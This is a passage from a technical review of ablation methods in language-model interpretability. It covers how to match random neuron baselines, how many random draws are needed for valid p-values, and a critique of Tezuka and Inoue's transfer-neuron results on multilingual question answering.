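The usual remedy is to draw as many random neurons from each layer as the targeted set has there. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of control for 5,228 neurons tied to parts of speech, 1.1 percent of the model's total. Switching them off changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2 percent of the time, against 3.6 percent for the random neurons. Matching by layer rules out the neurons' distribution across layers as the cause of this difference, but the chosen neurons could still have had more effect because they were more active than others in the same layer.

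Drawing random neurons from a range of layers, such as 1 to 20, matches the chosen neurons less closely than drawing the same number from each layer as were chosen there. Type-1 neurons are most common in the first layer and the middle ones, so a draw spread evenly over the range would include too few neurons from those layers.

Matching by module matters when a study counts rows or columns of the attention matrices as neurons, as Zhao and colleagues do. If the control neurons came only from feed-forward layers, a larger effect from ablating the chosen neurons could simply mean that attention is more fragile. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which looks for a few neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, therefore includes random controls drawn from the same type of weight matrix, and others from the same type in the same layer. Sets made up only of feed-forward units don't need this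 matching.

### Activation frequency and size

Even when the random neurons come from the same layer as the chosen ones, the most obvious other explanation for a difference in ablation effects is that the two groups differ in activity. Both how often the neurons activate and how strongly need to be matched, because average activation doesn't separate the two. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token in a hundred and is zero on the rest has the same average as one that stays at 0.1 on every token, but zeroing it makes a large change on a few tokens instead of a small change on all of them.

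*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) gives an example of large activations inflating an apparent effect. It studies OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model with 147,456 feed-forward neurons. For each element of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, Wilam selected the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly relative to their ordinary variation. One version measured this variation separately for 20 kinds of position in the text. A cruder version used a single figure for all positions, so it also picked up neurons whose activations are large only because of a token's position. At the end of training, zeroing the first kind of set raised the model's loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing random sets with the same number of neurons. For the cruder sets, the median was 0.73. Wilam's explanation is that zeroing neurons with larger activations tends to raise the loss more,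 which made the cruder sets look more important.

Few studies match their controls on activity. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did so in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* for 26 units in Llama-3.3-70B. The units were latents of a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. The researchers pushed the model off topic by adding an unrelated feature to its residual stream, then counted how often it explicitly started again and gave a better answer. The model did this in 3.8 percent of responses with the 26 latents intact, and in 2.8 percent with them set to zero.

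For the control, McKenzie and colleagues measured how often and how strongly each latent was active in ordinary responses, without the push. They then drew three random sets of 26 latents with similar values on both measures and repeated the experiment with the same prompts and random seeds. The self-correction rate was 4.2 percent, a rise within the margin of error. This is decent evidence against the idea that zeroing any 26 similarly active latents would reduce self-correction.

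However, the controls were matched on activity in ordinary responses, while the ablation took place in responses that the researchers had pushed off topic. The targeted latents were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages before a self-correction as in responses without a self-correction, so they may well have been more active than their controls in those passages.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) reports a mismatch of this sort. The study zeroed model features that resembled activity in human brain scans, and paired each with a control feature that had a similar firing rate and average activation. It matched them using model states averaged over the duration of a scan, which covers several tokens. But the zeroing acts on individual tokens, and there the controls had less activation than the targeted features. In a multilingual experiment, the equivalent precaution is to measure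 activations on the same kind of questions, in the same language and at the same token positions as the ablation will affect. Activation statistics from English web text could be badly wrong for Thai questions.

When the intervention replaces activations instead of zeroing them, the baseline should match the size of the shift. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* matched shifts in units of each neuron's standard deviation. Shifting the random neurons did the same small damage in the target language as in other languages, as expected of generic damage, while shifting the selected neurons did almost all of its damage in the target language. Equal shifts in standard deviations can still differ in absolute size, and the neurons' value vectors can differ in length, so this control doesn't fully equalize how much each shift changes the residual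 stream.

### Weight norm and direction

A neuron's weight norm is the length of its weight vectors. Matching on weight norm alone would miss differences in activation, so for zero ablation it is better to match the product of activation size and weight norm, |αᵢ|‖**v**ᵢ‖, which PLND uses as a neuron's importance. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* tests the weight-norm explanation more directly by removing the neurons with the largest norms. This harms the model but doesn't reproduce the collapse.

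One practical method is to sort the unselected neurons of each layer into bands by this product, then randomly draw from each band as many neurons as the targeted set has there. This can produce many random sets, whereas pairing each targeted neuron with its nearest match produces only one.

Even when controls match transfer neurons one by one, ablating the transfer neurons could cause a much larger total disturbance. Their selection score favors neurons that push the stream towards the same point, so their contributions partly add up, while those of random neurons mostly cancel. At the extreme, 1,000 vectors of length 1 that all point the same way add up to a vector of length 1,000, while 1,000 in random directions add up to one of length about 32. A stricter control would use neurons that push together towards some arbitrary point. If ablating those did as little harm as ablating ordinary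 random neurons, the harm from ablating transfer neurons would depend on the particular direction of their contributions, not just on how well they line up.

Sometimes no random control can closely match the chosen neurons. If a method takes the most active neurons in a layer, for example, all the remaining ones are less active. A partial solution is to use neurons that the same method selected for a different task or language, since both sets should reflect the method's general biases. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports such a comparison in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Replacing the activations of the top 0.1 percent of neurons for language tasks with their values on an alternative input lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points. Doing the same to neurons selected for other kinds of task lowered it by 0.4 points. In a multilingual study, the neurons selected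 for German could serve as a control for those selected for Japanese on Japanese questions, provided the two sets are similar in size and layer.

### How many random sets

A well-matched random set is still only one draw, and another draw might do much more or much less damage. With several draws, a researcher can calculate how unusual the targeted loss would be if the targeted set were just another random set. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses the standard formula for this Monte Carlo p-value:

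$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

The p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of random sets and b is the number of them that do at least as much damage as the targeted set. If the targeted set were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1 sets by damage. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(N + 1), and its chance of coming second or better would be 2/(N + 1). Adding 1 to both b and N counts the targeted set itself. Otherwise p would be zero whenever every random set did less damage than the targeted set, and no finite number of draws can justify a p-value of zero.

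The number of draws therefore limits how small p can get.

| Random sets | Smallest possible p | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | |
| 3 | 0.25 | McKenzie and colleagues |
| 5 | 0.17 | Borobia and colleagues |
| 19 | 0.05 | |
| 99 | 0.01 | |
| 320 | 1/321, or 0.0031 | Wilam |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001, or 0.0010 | Huang |

With nineteen random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A single draw is even weaker than the table shows, because it also gives no estimate of how much the effect varies across random sets. If ablating one random set lowers the score by 0.02, we can't tell whether that drop is typical or unusual.

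The average over a handful of random draws can also be badly wrong. In the experiment by Borobia and colleagues, a random set of six of the 24 layers has a one in four chance of including the first layer, so five sets will all miss it about 24 percent of the time. The average would then have been around 350 instead of 41,154, and the targeted layers would have looked more important than random ones instead of much less important.

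Wilam found that the damage from random sets of neurons had a long tail in the later stages of training, because a few sets happened to contain neurons the model relies on heavily. The spread also kept growing as more sets were drawn. To see why, suppose five of the 286,720 neurons in layers 1 to 20 of LLaMA3-8B are critical. A random set of 1,000 has about a 1.7 percent chance of including at least one of them. The chance that at least one set includes a critical neuron is 28 percent with 19 sets and 83 percent with 100. The first set that does would sharply increase the standard deviation.

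For this reason, Wilam did not report the results in standard deviations above random. The main comparison was how many of 16 Python elements had a targeted loss above the average loss over 200 random sets. At the end of training, 14 did. The median excess was 0.40, the same as in an earlier run with only 20 random sets, so a median over 16 elements seems to stabilize with far fewer random sets than the tail does.

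Wilam also tested each element separately against 320 random sets. At the end of training, eight of the 16 targeted sets did more damage than every random set, so each had p = 1/321. Because running 16 tests raises the chance of a false positive, Wilam used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 16, the next by 15 and so on. Sixteen times 1/321 is 0.0498, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 200 random sets, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 0.08, so no element could have passed, however much damage its targeted set did. A study that tests many languages also needs enough random sets for its smallest possible p-value to stay below the threshold after correction.

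### More questions do not replace more draws

The difference between the effects of ablating the chosen neurons and ablating random ones depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test set and which neurons happen to be in the random set. A significance test can account for the chance in sampling questions but ignore the chance in sampling neurons.

Verma and colleagues used LAPE to find language-specific neurons, then kept those that LAPE still selected after the words in each sentence were shuffled. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing these neurons multiplied perplexity on Hindi text by 2.79, while zeroing the random control multiplied it by 1.06. A paired t-test comparing the two ablations on each of 100 sentences gave p = 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Pairing is sensible because it cancels out differences in difficulty between sentences. But the test's sample is the 100 sentences, so the tiny p-value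 shows that this targeted set and this control differ reliably across sentences and doesn't show how a different random set would have behaved.

Results for Gemma-2-2B suggest that the difference could be large. Across languages and set sizes, the random controls multiplied perplexity by anything from 0.15 to 3.15, so some made the model's predictions much worse and others, unexpectedly, made them much better. On Chinese text, zeroing the targeted neurons lowered perplexity to 0.84 times its normal value, while the control lowered it to 0.15 times. The paired test gave p = 2.0 × 10⁻⁵², even though the targeted ablation had done no damage. Testing 10,000 sentences would have made that p-value even smaller without showing how much results vary between random sets.

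A better analysis would average the scores over all questions for each random set, then compare the targeted set's average with the averages of many random sets. It can also report the uncertainty from the questions.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

Huang's October 2026 experiment shows what 1,000 draws can establish, and how other mistakes can invalidate an ablation before any statistical analysis. Huang used GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, where heads are the parallel units within an attention layer. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured the effect on a copying task, in which the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth.

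An attention layer places the outputs of its heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing one head's segment before the mixing removes that head. Huang found that an existing piece of code instead zeroed a segment of the same width after the mixing, where every number already combines all the heads. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

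The same mistake is possible with feed-forward neurons. In LLaMA3-8B, a feed-forward layer has 14,336 activations, and its output has 4,096 numbers. Code that zeroes position 3,000 of the output instead of activation 3,000 will run without an error, but it erases one coordinate of the neurons' combined output. A random baseline might not expose the mistake, because the same code would also ablate the random neurons wrongly.

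Accuracy can also hide the effects of ablation when it is near its floor or ceiling. GPT-2 small got 0 percent of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5 percent of the copying problems right, and there an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes in both cases. Borobia and colleagues saw a floor effect when they removed 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B's 24 layers. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.202 after removing targeted layers and 0.199 after removing random ones. Both versions of the model were too damaged for accuracy to distinguish them, but perplexity was about 268,000 with the targeted layers removed and 1.7 million with the random ones removed.

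Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying problems, then measured their effects again on 100 other problems. Three of the five were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. For the first control, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from all 144 heads. The second control used 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five, but none of the chosen heads.

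| Heads | Average drop in log-probability | Range of the middle 90 percent of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No random set in either group reached 0.412, so p was 1/1,001 in both comparisons. Matching by layer raised the average effect of the random sets from 0.029 to 0.051, which suggests that layer position accounted for only a small part of the damage.

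The 1,000 draws took little compute because Huang didn't run the model again for each one. Each draw averages the effects of zeroing five heads one at a time, as does the figure for the chosen five, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of zeroing all five together. Two heads may do the same job, in which case losing both is worse than the separate losses suggest, and self-repair may also differ. Sets of 1,000 neurons allow far more such interactions, so the model has to be run with all the neurons in each random set zeroed at once. With 99 random sets and 1,000 questions in each of five languages, this means 495,000 answers. The compute required probably helps explain why many studies use so few draws.

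Huang also tested whether ablating the five heads hurt copying more than addition. It did, by 0.139, but 7.8 percent of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a larger run with 500 problems per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274, although ablating the five heads still hurt copying more than ablating any random set. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, showed a clear difference between the tasks (p = 0.001). In GPT-2, the effect of ablating the five heads on copying far exceeded the matched random baseline, but there was no clear evidence that their role was specific to copying.

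### An example with 99 random sets

Suppose a model has a token F1 of 0.45 on 1,000 Japanese questions. A researcher zeroes 1,000 neurons, selected on separate text, and the score falls to 0.30, a targeted loss of 0.15. The researcher then draws 99 random sets, each with the same number of neurons in every layer and similar values of |αᵢ|‖**v**ᵢ‖ on Japanese questions, and runs all of them on the same 1,000 questions. These are the invented losses:

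| Random sets | Loss in token F1 for each set |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 |

The losses add up to 2.97, so the average is 0.03 and the targeted set's loss exceeds the random average by 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12. One random set did at least as much damage as the targeted set, so b = 1 and p = 2/100 = 0.02.

The random losses have a standard deviation of 0.037, so the targeted loss is 3.2 standard deviations above their average. That would give a p-value of about 0.0006 if the random losses were normally distributed, but they aren't, and the worst random set did twice as much damage as the targeted one. Leaving that set out would raise the figure from 3.2 to 5.1 standard deviations.

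With only one random set, the researcher would most likely have seen a loss of 0.02 and reported a gap of 0.13, without learning that a random set could cause a loss of 0.31. With 19 of the 99 sets, the researcher would have had an 81 percent chance of missing the worst one, in which case the result would have been p = 0.05.

If Japanese were one of five languages in the study, a simple correction would multiply its p-value by five, giving 0.10. Even if no random set had reached 0.15, the corrected value would have been exactly 0.05. A researcher who plans to test five languages separately therefore needs more than 99 draws for each. With 999, the smallest corrected value would be 0.005, and the result could stay below 0.05 even if a few random sets happened to contain critical neurons.

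## Transfer neurons and question answering in MKQA and MMLU-ProX

Tezuka and Inoue's study of transfer neurons is the clearest example of the method because it has fixed targeted sets, a random baseline and two question-answering tests. For each language, they zeroed the 1,000 top-scoring Type-1 neurons from layers 1 to 20, then 1,000 random neurons from the same layers. They prompted LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and the more multilingually focused Aya Expanse 8B zero-shot in Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian. The sentences they used to find the neurons seem to come from Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, so the test questions probably did not influence which neurons they chose.

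### Effects inside the model

Tezuka and Inoue also checked whether zeroing the neurons had the internal effect the hypothesis predicts. In an intact model's middle layers, the vectors for an English sentence and its translation are more similar than those for two unrelated sentences. Zeroing the Type-1 neurons removed most of this difference, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. Some of the difference remained in Dutch and Italian, which Tezuka and Inoue attribute to those languages already being close to English.

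The severity of the ablation was also measured, for each language, by the cosine similarity between the average sentence vectors at layer 20 with and without the Type-1 neurons. A value of 1 means the average kept its direction, and 0 means the new direction is unrelated to the old one.

| Model | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | −0.021 | −0.090 | 0.055 | −0.150 |
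| Mistral-7B | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.840 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.885 | 0.951 | 0.923 | 0.946 |

In LLaMA3-8B, the average vector completely lost its usual direction. Later layers may be unable to use a vector this far from normal for any purpose, so worse answers from this model are only weak evidence for the hypothesis that ablation harms answers by keeping questions out of the shared space. The other two models are better tests of the hypothesis because their vectors mostly kept their direction.

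### Losses on MKQA

Tezuka and Inoue report MKQA results only for questions that the intact model answered with a token F1 above 0.5 or, in a stricter version, above 0.8. The table shows the change in average F1 on those questions.

| Model | Original F1 | Neurons zeroed | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Above 0.5 | Type-1 | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
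| | | Random | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| | Above 0.8 | Type-1 | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.62 |
| | | Random | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Above 0.5 | Type-1 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| | | Random | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.02 |
| | Above 0.8 | Type-1 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| | | Random | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Above 0.5 | Type-1 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
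| | | Random | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.01 |
| | Above 0.8 | Type-1 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| | | Random | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

Zeroing the Type-1 neurons reduced performance more than zeroing random ones in all 24 comparisons, but the gap varied a lot. In LLaMA3-8B, with the 0.5 cut-off, the gap was 0.45 in Italian and 0.05 in Korean, although the intact model averaged 0.64 in both. In Mistral-7B, it was 0.19 in Italian and 0.05 in both Japanese and Korean.

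Part of the loss could come from wordier answers. Even before ablation, LLaMA3-8B seems to have usually added something to the answer. It averaged only 0.82 on Italian questions above the 0.8 cut-off, so at most about one answer in eight can have matched the reference perfectly. A one-word answer with one extra word scores 0.67, and a two-word answer with one extra word scores 0.8. A second extra word would lower these scores to 0.5 and 0.67. An ablation that added one more token to every answer would therefore lower scores by about 0.15, the same as LLaMA3-8B's Japanese loss, without making any answer wrong. One more token could not explain a loss of 0.49. Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B averaged between 0.89 and 0.96 above the stricter cut-off, so many of their answers must have matched exactly.

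### Keeping only well-answered questions

Researchers can reasonably drop questions the model already gets wrong, since ablation can't make those answers worse. But choosing questions by their original score creates a bias. Some of the good answers were lucky, meaning a small change to the computation would have produced a different answer. Any disturbance will spoil some of these. It will also turn some bad answers into good ones, but the researcher has dropped those questions.

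Suppose a model reliably answers 100 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Another 200 are borderline, and the model gets each right half the time depending on trivial details. The intact model gets 200 questions right, of which 100 are borderline, and the researcher keeps only those 200. Suppose an ablation removes no knowledge but randomly changes which borderline questions the model gets right. About 50 of the 100 borderline questions that were kept become wrong, and the score on the kept questions falls from 1.00 to about 0.75. About 50 of the discarded questions become right, so the model still answers about 200 of the 1,000 correctly.

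The random baseline uses the same kept questions, so it has the same bias, but only in proportion to how much it disturbs the model. If zeroing random neurons makes the model choose again on only a fifth of the borderline questions, about 10 of the lucky answers become wrong and the score drops by 0.05. The targeted ablation then appears to lower the score by 0.20 more than the random one, even though neither made the model worse overall. The baseline would remove the bias completely only if it changed as many borderline answers as the targeted ablation did. Zeroing Tezuka and Inoue's random neurons barely changed the model's internal vectors, so it probably changed far fewer of these answers.

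The results for the two cut-offs are compatible with some bias of this kind. In LLaMA3-8B, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the random losses from 0.01–0.04 to 0.03–0.09, though this may be entirely because higher scores have further to fall. In Dutch, the targeted loss stayed at 0.41 while the random loss tripled, so the gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.32.

Question selection can't plausibly explain the largest losses. LLaMA3-8B's Italian average fell from 0.64 to 0.15, and a harmless disturbance could cause that only if almost every good answer had been lucky. But selection could explain much of a gap of 0.05, such as Mistral-7B's in Japanese and Korean. The simplest check would be to also report the average over all questions. A researcher could also choose the questions with one wording of the prompt and compare all three runs, including the intact one, with another wording. Lucky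 answers would then no longer inflate the intact score.

### Scores of zero on MMLU-ProX

Tezuka and Inoue repeated the experiment on MMLU-ProX, where they report accuracy on all questions without selecting them by initial score. They tested Japanese, Korean and French. French replaced Dutch and Italian, which the evaluation software did not cover.

| Model | Language | Intact | Random neurons zeroed | Type-1 neurons zeroed |
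|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Japanese | 20.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| | Korean | 21.2% | 21.0% | 0% |
| | French | 27.1% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Japanese | 17.5% | 17.1% | 7.2% |
| | Korean | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.5% |
| | French | 24.6% | 24.6% | 14.8% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Japanese | 26.5% | 26.4% | 16.9% |
| | Korean | 27.0% | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| | French | 32.1% | 31.9% | 23.7% |

LLaMA3-8B scored zero in every one of the 14 subjects in all three languages. These scores are far too low to measure lost knowledge, although they look like the strongest result in the study. The questions come from *MMLU-Pro* (2024), an English test with ten options per question to make lucky guesses rarer. A model guessing at random would get about 10 percent right, as would one that always chose the same letter. The chance of guessing wrong on 100 such questions in a row is about 1 in 38,000.

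The likely explanation is that the scoring software found no answers to mark. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) mainly had models write out their reasoning before giving a letter. Software for scoring such tests usually searches the text for a set phrase, such as "the answer is (C)", and extracts the letter. If the phrase is missing, the answer counts as wrong, regardless of the model's knowledge.

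In a separate test, Tezuka and Inoue gave the models open-ended writing tasks, such as an email to a supervisor, and read 50 texts per language themselves, using machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian. LLaMA3-8B produced gibberish in every language when they zeroed its Type-1 neurons. A model producing gibberish would almost never write the required phrase.

The number of solved examples in Tezuka and Inoue's prompts is less certain. Xuan and colleagues mainly used five, and also ran the test with none. Tezuka and Inoue say they used the same settings as for MKQA, which implies none. But they used the same evaluation software as Xuan and colleagues. The command in the benchmark's code repository, *MMLU-ProX* (2025), leaves the number at the software's default, which is usually five for this family of tests. Examples would show the model the expected phrase, so the number could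 affect how often it writes a readable answer.

#### Partial losses in the other models

Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B kept part of their scores. If r is the share of questions with a readable answer and a is the accuracy on those questions, then

$$\text{score} = r \times a$$

Mistral-7B scored 4.5 percent in Korean. If its readable answers were correct at least 10 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing, then at most 45 percent of its answers were readable and at least 55 percent were unreadable. By the same calculation, at least 28 percent of its Japanese answers were unreadable. The calculation gives no minimum for French, where the model still scored above the guessing rate.

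The results for individual subjects also suggest a problem with answer format. With Type-1 neurons zeroed, Mistral-7B answered 0.14 percent of the Korean biology questions and 11.3 percent of the economics questions correctly. Guessing would give 10 percent in both. Failing to finish answers in the expected form could push biology so far below that rate, but a general loss of Korean comprehension would not.

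Unreadable answers might account for the whole loss. Mistral-7B's score of 4.5 percent in Korean would result if its readable answers were as accurate as before but the share of readable answers fell to 29 percent of its usual level. For Aya Expanse 8B, that share would have to fall to between 64 and 74 percent of its usual level, depending on the language.

That seems less likely for Aya Expanse 8B, because Tezuka and Inoue found its writing generally stable and coherent after the ablation. The model's losses of 8 to 10 points are probably the study's best evidence that Type-1 neurons matter for choosing the right answer. Still, a model that reasons at length can make mistakes at many points before it reaches the final phrase, and Aya Expanse 8B became more repetitive in Japanese.

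The random baseline doesn't show whether the Type-1 neurons matter for reasoning. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than half a point in every case, so the model's answers evidently stayed readable. The comparison therefore shows only that the Type-1 neurons matter more than random ones for producing an answer that the software can mark. Reporting the share of readable answers in each run would help to settle the question about reasoning.

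Another option is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the ten answer letters. This always yields an answer, although it may differ from the one the model would have written. Zeroing fewer neurons, such as 100, might have left LLaMA3-8B able to write. Tezuka and Inoue tried sets of 3,000 and 5,000 in their similarity measurements.

#### Gibberish on one test and good answers on another

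LLaMA3-8B still had an average F1 of 0.58 on the selected Korean MKQA questions after the same kind of ablation that reduced its score to zero on MMLU-ProX. Answer length may explain the difference. An MKQA answer is often a name or a date, which the model might produce before its text becomes incoherent, provided generation stops soon afterwards. An answer with written-out reasoning needs many more tokens, and each one depends on those before it. The MKQA results are therefore more informative about the model's knowledge than the MMLU-ProX zeros, although they also have problems.

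### Why Dutch and Italian lose most

In all three models, Italian had the largest loss on MKQA with either cut-off. With the 0.5 cut-off, Dutch had the second-largest loss in every model, and Japanese and Korean lost less. These results conflict with the simplest version of the hypothesis. If Type-1 neurons move questions into an English-centred space, languages that start near English should need them least.

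How much the model's internal vectors changed doesn't explain this pattern. In LLaMA3-8B, the order of the losses matches the cosine similarities at layer 20, with Italian changing most and Korean least. But in Aya Expanse 8B, the average Japanese vector changed most, while Japanese F1 fell least. The Italian vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.946, yet Italian F1 fell by 0.28.

#### Neurons with a general role

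The sets for Dutch and Italian may contain many neurons that the model needs in every language. The English and Dutch averages are close together, so their midpoint, the target for Type-1 neurons, is also close to where Dutch sentences normally are. A neuron can then score highly by helping to build the vector that the model produces for almost any sentence. Removing it would do harm, but not by stopping Dutch from becoming more like English.

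Several of Tezuka and Inoue's measurements support this. In LLaMA3-8B, the Dutch and Italian sets share about 857 of their 1,000 neurons, or 75 percent of their union. The Japanese and Dutch sets share about 561. Tezuka and Inoue also calculated how much of the variation in each neuron's activation depends on whether a sentence is in the target language. The average was 3 percent for Dutch and Italian, 5 percent for Korean and 16 percent for Japanese.

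Swapping the sets between languages also had similar effects. When LLaMA3-8B processed Italian text, zeroing the Japanese set gave a similarity of −0.187, compared with −0.150 for the Italian set. Tezuka and Inoue conclude that most Type-1 neurons are not specific to a language. They expect this because all languages are supposed to move towards the same place.

Tezuka and Inoue report no question-answering scores for English, which would have been a useful test case. On the simplest reading of the hypothesis, English questions are already in the right space, so zeroing Type-1 neurons should hardly lower English scores. If English scores fell as much as Italian scores, the neurons would appear to serve a more general function.

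#### Scoring in Japanese and Korean

The scoring may also hide part of the damage in Japanese. Tezuka and Inoue follow MKQA in using token F1, but they don't say how they split Japanese or Korean answers into tokens. If the scorer splits Japanese into single characters, a wrong answer can still get much of the credit. For example, if the right answer is アメリカ (America) and the ablated model answers アフリカ (Africa), three of the four characters match, so F1 is 0.75. The same mistake in Italian scores zero, because "America" and "Africa" are different words.

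This explanation is less convincing for Korean, which has spaces between words. If the scorer splits at the spaces, Korean answers get no credit for matching characters. They might even lose credit when they are correct, because Korean attaches grammatical particles to words, and a correct name with a particle would not match the reference. Scoring would then make Korean losses look larger, but in LLaMA3-8B they were the smallest of the four.

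Answers that switch to English keep more of their score in Dutch and Italian than in Japanese and Korean. This makes the Dutch and Italian losses look smaller than they are, so it can't explain why those losses are the largest.

MMLU-ProX offers an indirect check on the MKQA pattern because it scores answers by letter rather than by word overlap. Relative to the intact models, Mistral-7B's score fell by 59 percent in Japanese, 72 percent in Korean and 40 percent in French, and Aya Expanse 8B's fell by 36, 31 and 26 percent. French, the closest of the three to English, had the smallest relative drop in both models, which reverses the MKQA pattern. French may not behave like Dutch or Italian, and unreadable answers affect these figures, but the reversal suggests that the MKQA pattern is partly due to that test's scoring or questions.

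The questions differ between languages because Tezuka and Inoue selected them by the model's original score in each language. A model with weaker Japanese might pass the cut-off mostly on easy questions, and its scores on those would also drop less after an ablation.

Changes in style may also contribute to the MKQA losses. In the writing test, zeroing Mistral-7B's Type-1 neurons made its Italian much more repetitive and its Dutch shorter and more fragmented, while Japanese and Korean kept most of their structure. Its MKQA losses follow a similar order. Repetition lowers F1 directly. For example, a model that answers "Roma Roma Roma" instead of "Roma" scores 0.5. However, repetition is at most part of the explanation, because Aya Expanse 8B's largest MKQA loss was also in Italian, even though its Italian stayed close to its normal length and repetition.

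### The number of random sets

Tezuka and Inoue describe the baseline as 1,000 randomly sampled neurons but don't report how many times they drew a sample or how much the results varied between draws, so it is safest to assume one random set per comparison. The version they published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, describes the scoring, layers and baseline in the same way.

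With only one random set, no single comparison can have a p-value below 0.5, but the study makes several comparisons. With the 0.5 cut-off, the Type-1 set did more damage than the random set in all 12 combinations of model and language. If each targeted set were equivalent to a random set and all 12 comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. The comparisons aren't independent, because the targeted sets for different languages overlap heavily within a model, and the random sets may overlap too. If only the three models count as independent, the chance is 1 in 8, and the real strength of the evidence is somewhere between the two.

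The random losses are small in every model and language, so a typical random set probably does far less damage than the Type-1 set does in Italian. But a few draws can easily miss a rare set that contains critical neurons, and if the random losses varied widely, the smallest gaps would become doubtful first. Tezuka and Inoue have released their code and say that one A100 GPU is enough to reproduce every experiment, so running more random sets should be feasible.

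Even with more random sets, the Type-1 neurons would probably still make larger contributions to the residual stream than the random ones. A random set with equally large contributions might do far more damage than the one in the study, especially in LLaMA3-8B, where the targeted ablation turned the stream away from its usual direction.

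## Language-specific and shared neurons in other question-answering experiments

Most Type-1 neurons were shared between languages, so Tezuka and Inoue's results leave open whether a model also needs neurons tied to a single language. Other groups have tested this with question answering, and their results seem to conflict. Zeroing part of a set that made up about 0.13 percent of the model clearly hurt performance in the chosen languages in one experiment, while zeroing almost 5 percent hardly hurt it in another. Much of the conflict arises because the groups define "language-specific" differently.

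### Zeroing one language's neurons in the early layers

In the earliest of these experiments, from 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, both now outdated. They used PLND to select a set of neurons for each language, then zeroed only the part of each set in the early, middle or last layers. If the early layers turn a question into something close to English, zeroing a language's neurons in those layers should worsen performance on questions in that language but not on questions in English.

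The experiment used XQuAD in German, Chinese and Spanish. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the columns headed "others" show the average over those three languages.

| Neurons zeroed | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Random, early layers | 57.8 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| Language-specific, early layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
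| Language-specific, middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Language-specific, last layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

Zeroing the early neurons cost Vicuna 7.9 points outside English, while an equal number of random neurons from the same layers cost nothing. Zhao and colleagues summarize such results with a difference score:

$$D = \Delta_{\text{Eng}} - \Delta_{\text{n-Eng}}$$

Each Δ is the score after the ablation minus the original score. Both terms are averages over the same three ablations, which separately zero the German, Chinese and Spanish neurons and test the model in the corresponding language and in English. A high D means that the ablations lowered scores in the other languages and left English scores mostly unchanged.

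For Vicuna's early layers, the paper reports an English loss of 0.5 points and a D of 7.4, but its own scores give a loss of 1.0 and a D of 6.9. Most of the discrepancy comes from one entry in the detailed results, which lists an English increase from 57.5 to 57.7 as a gain of 2.0 points. The discrepancy matters little because a score near 57 percent on 1,190 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, although some of that error cancels when both runs use the same questions.

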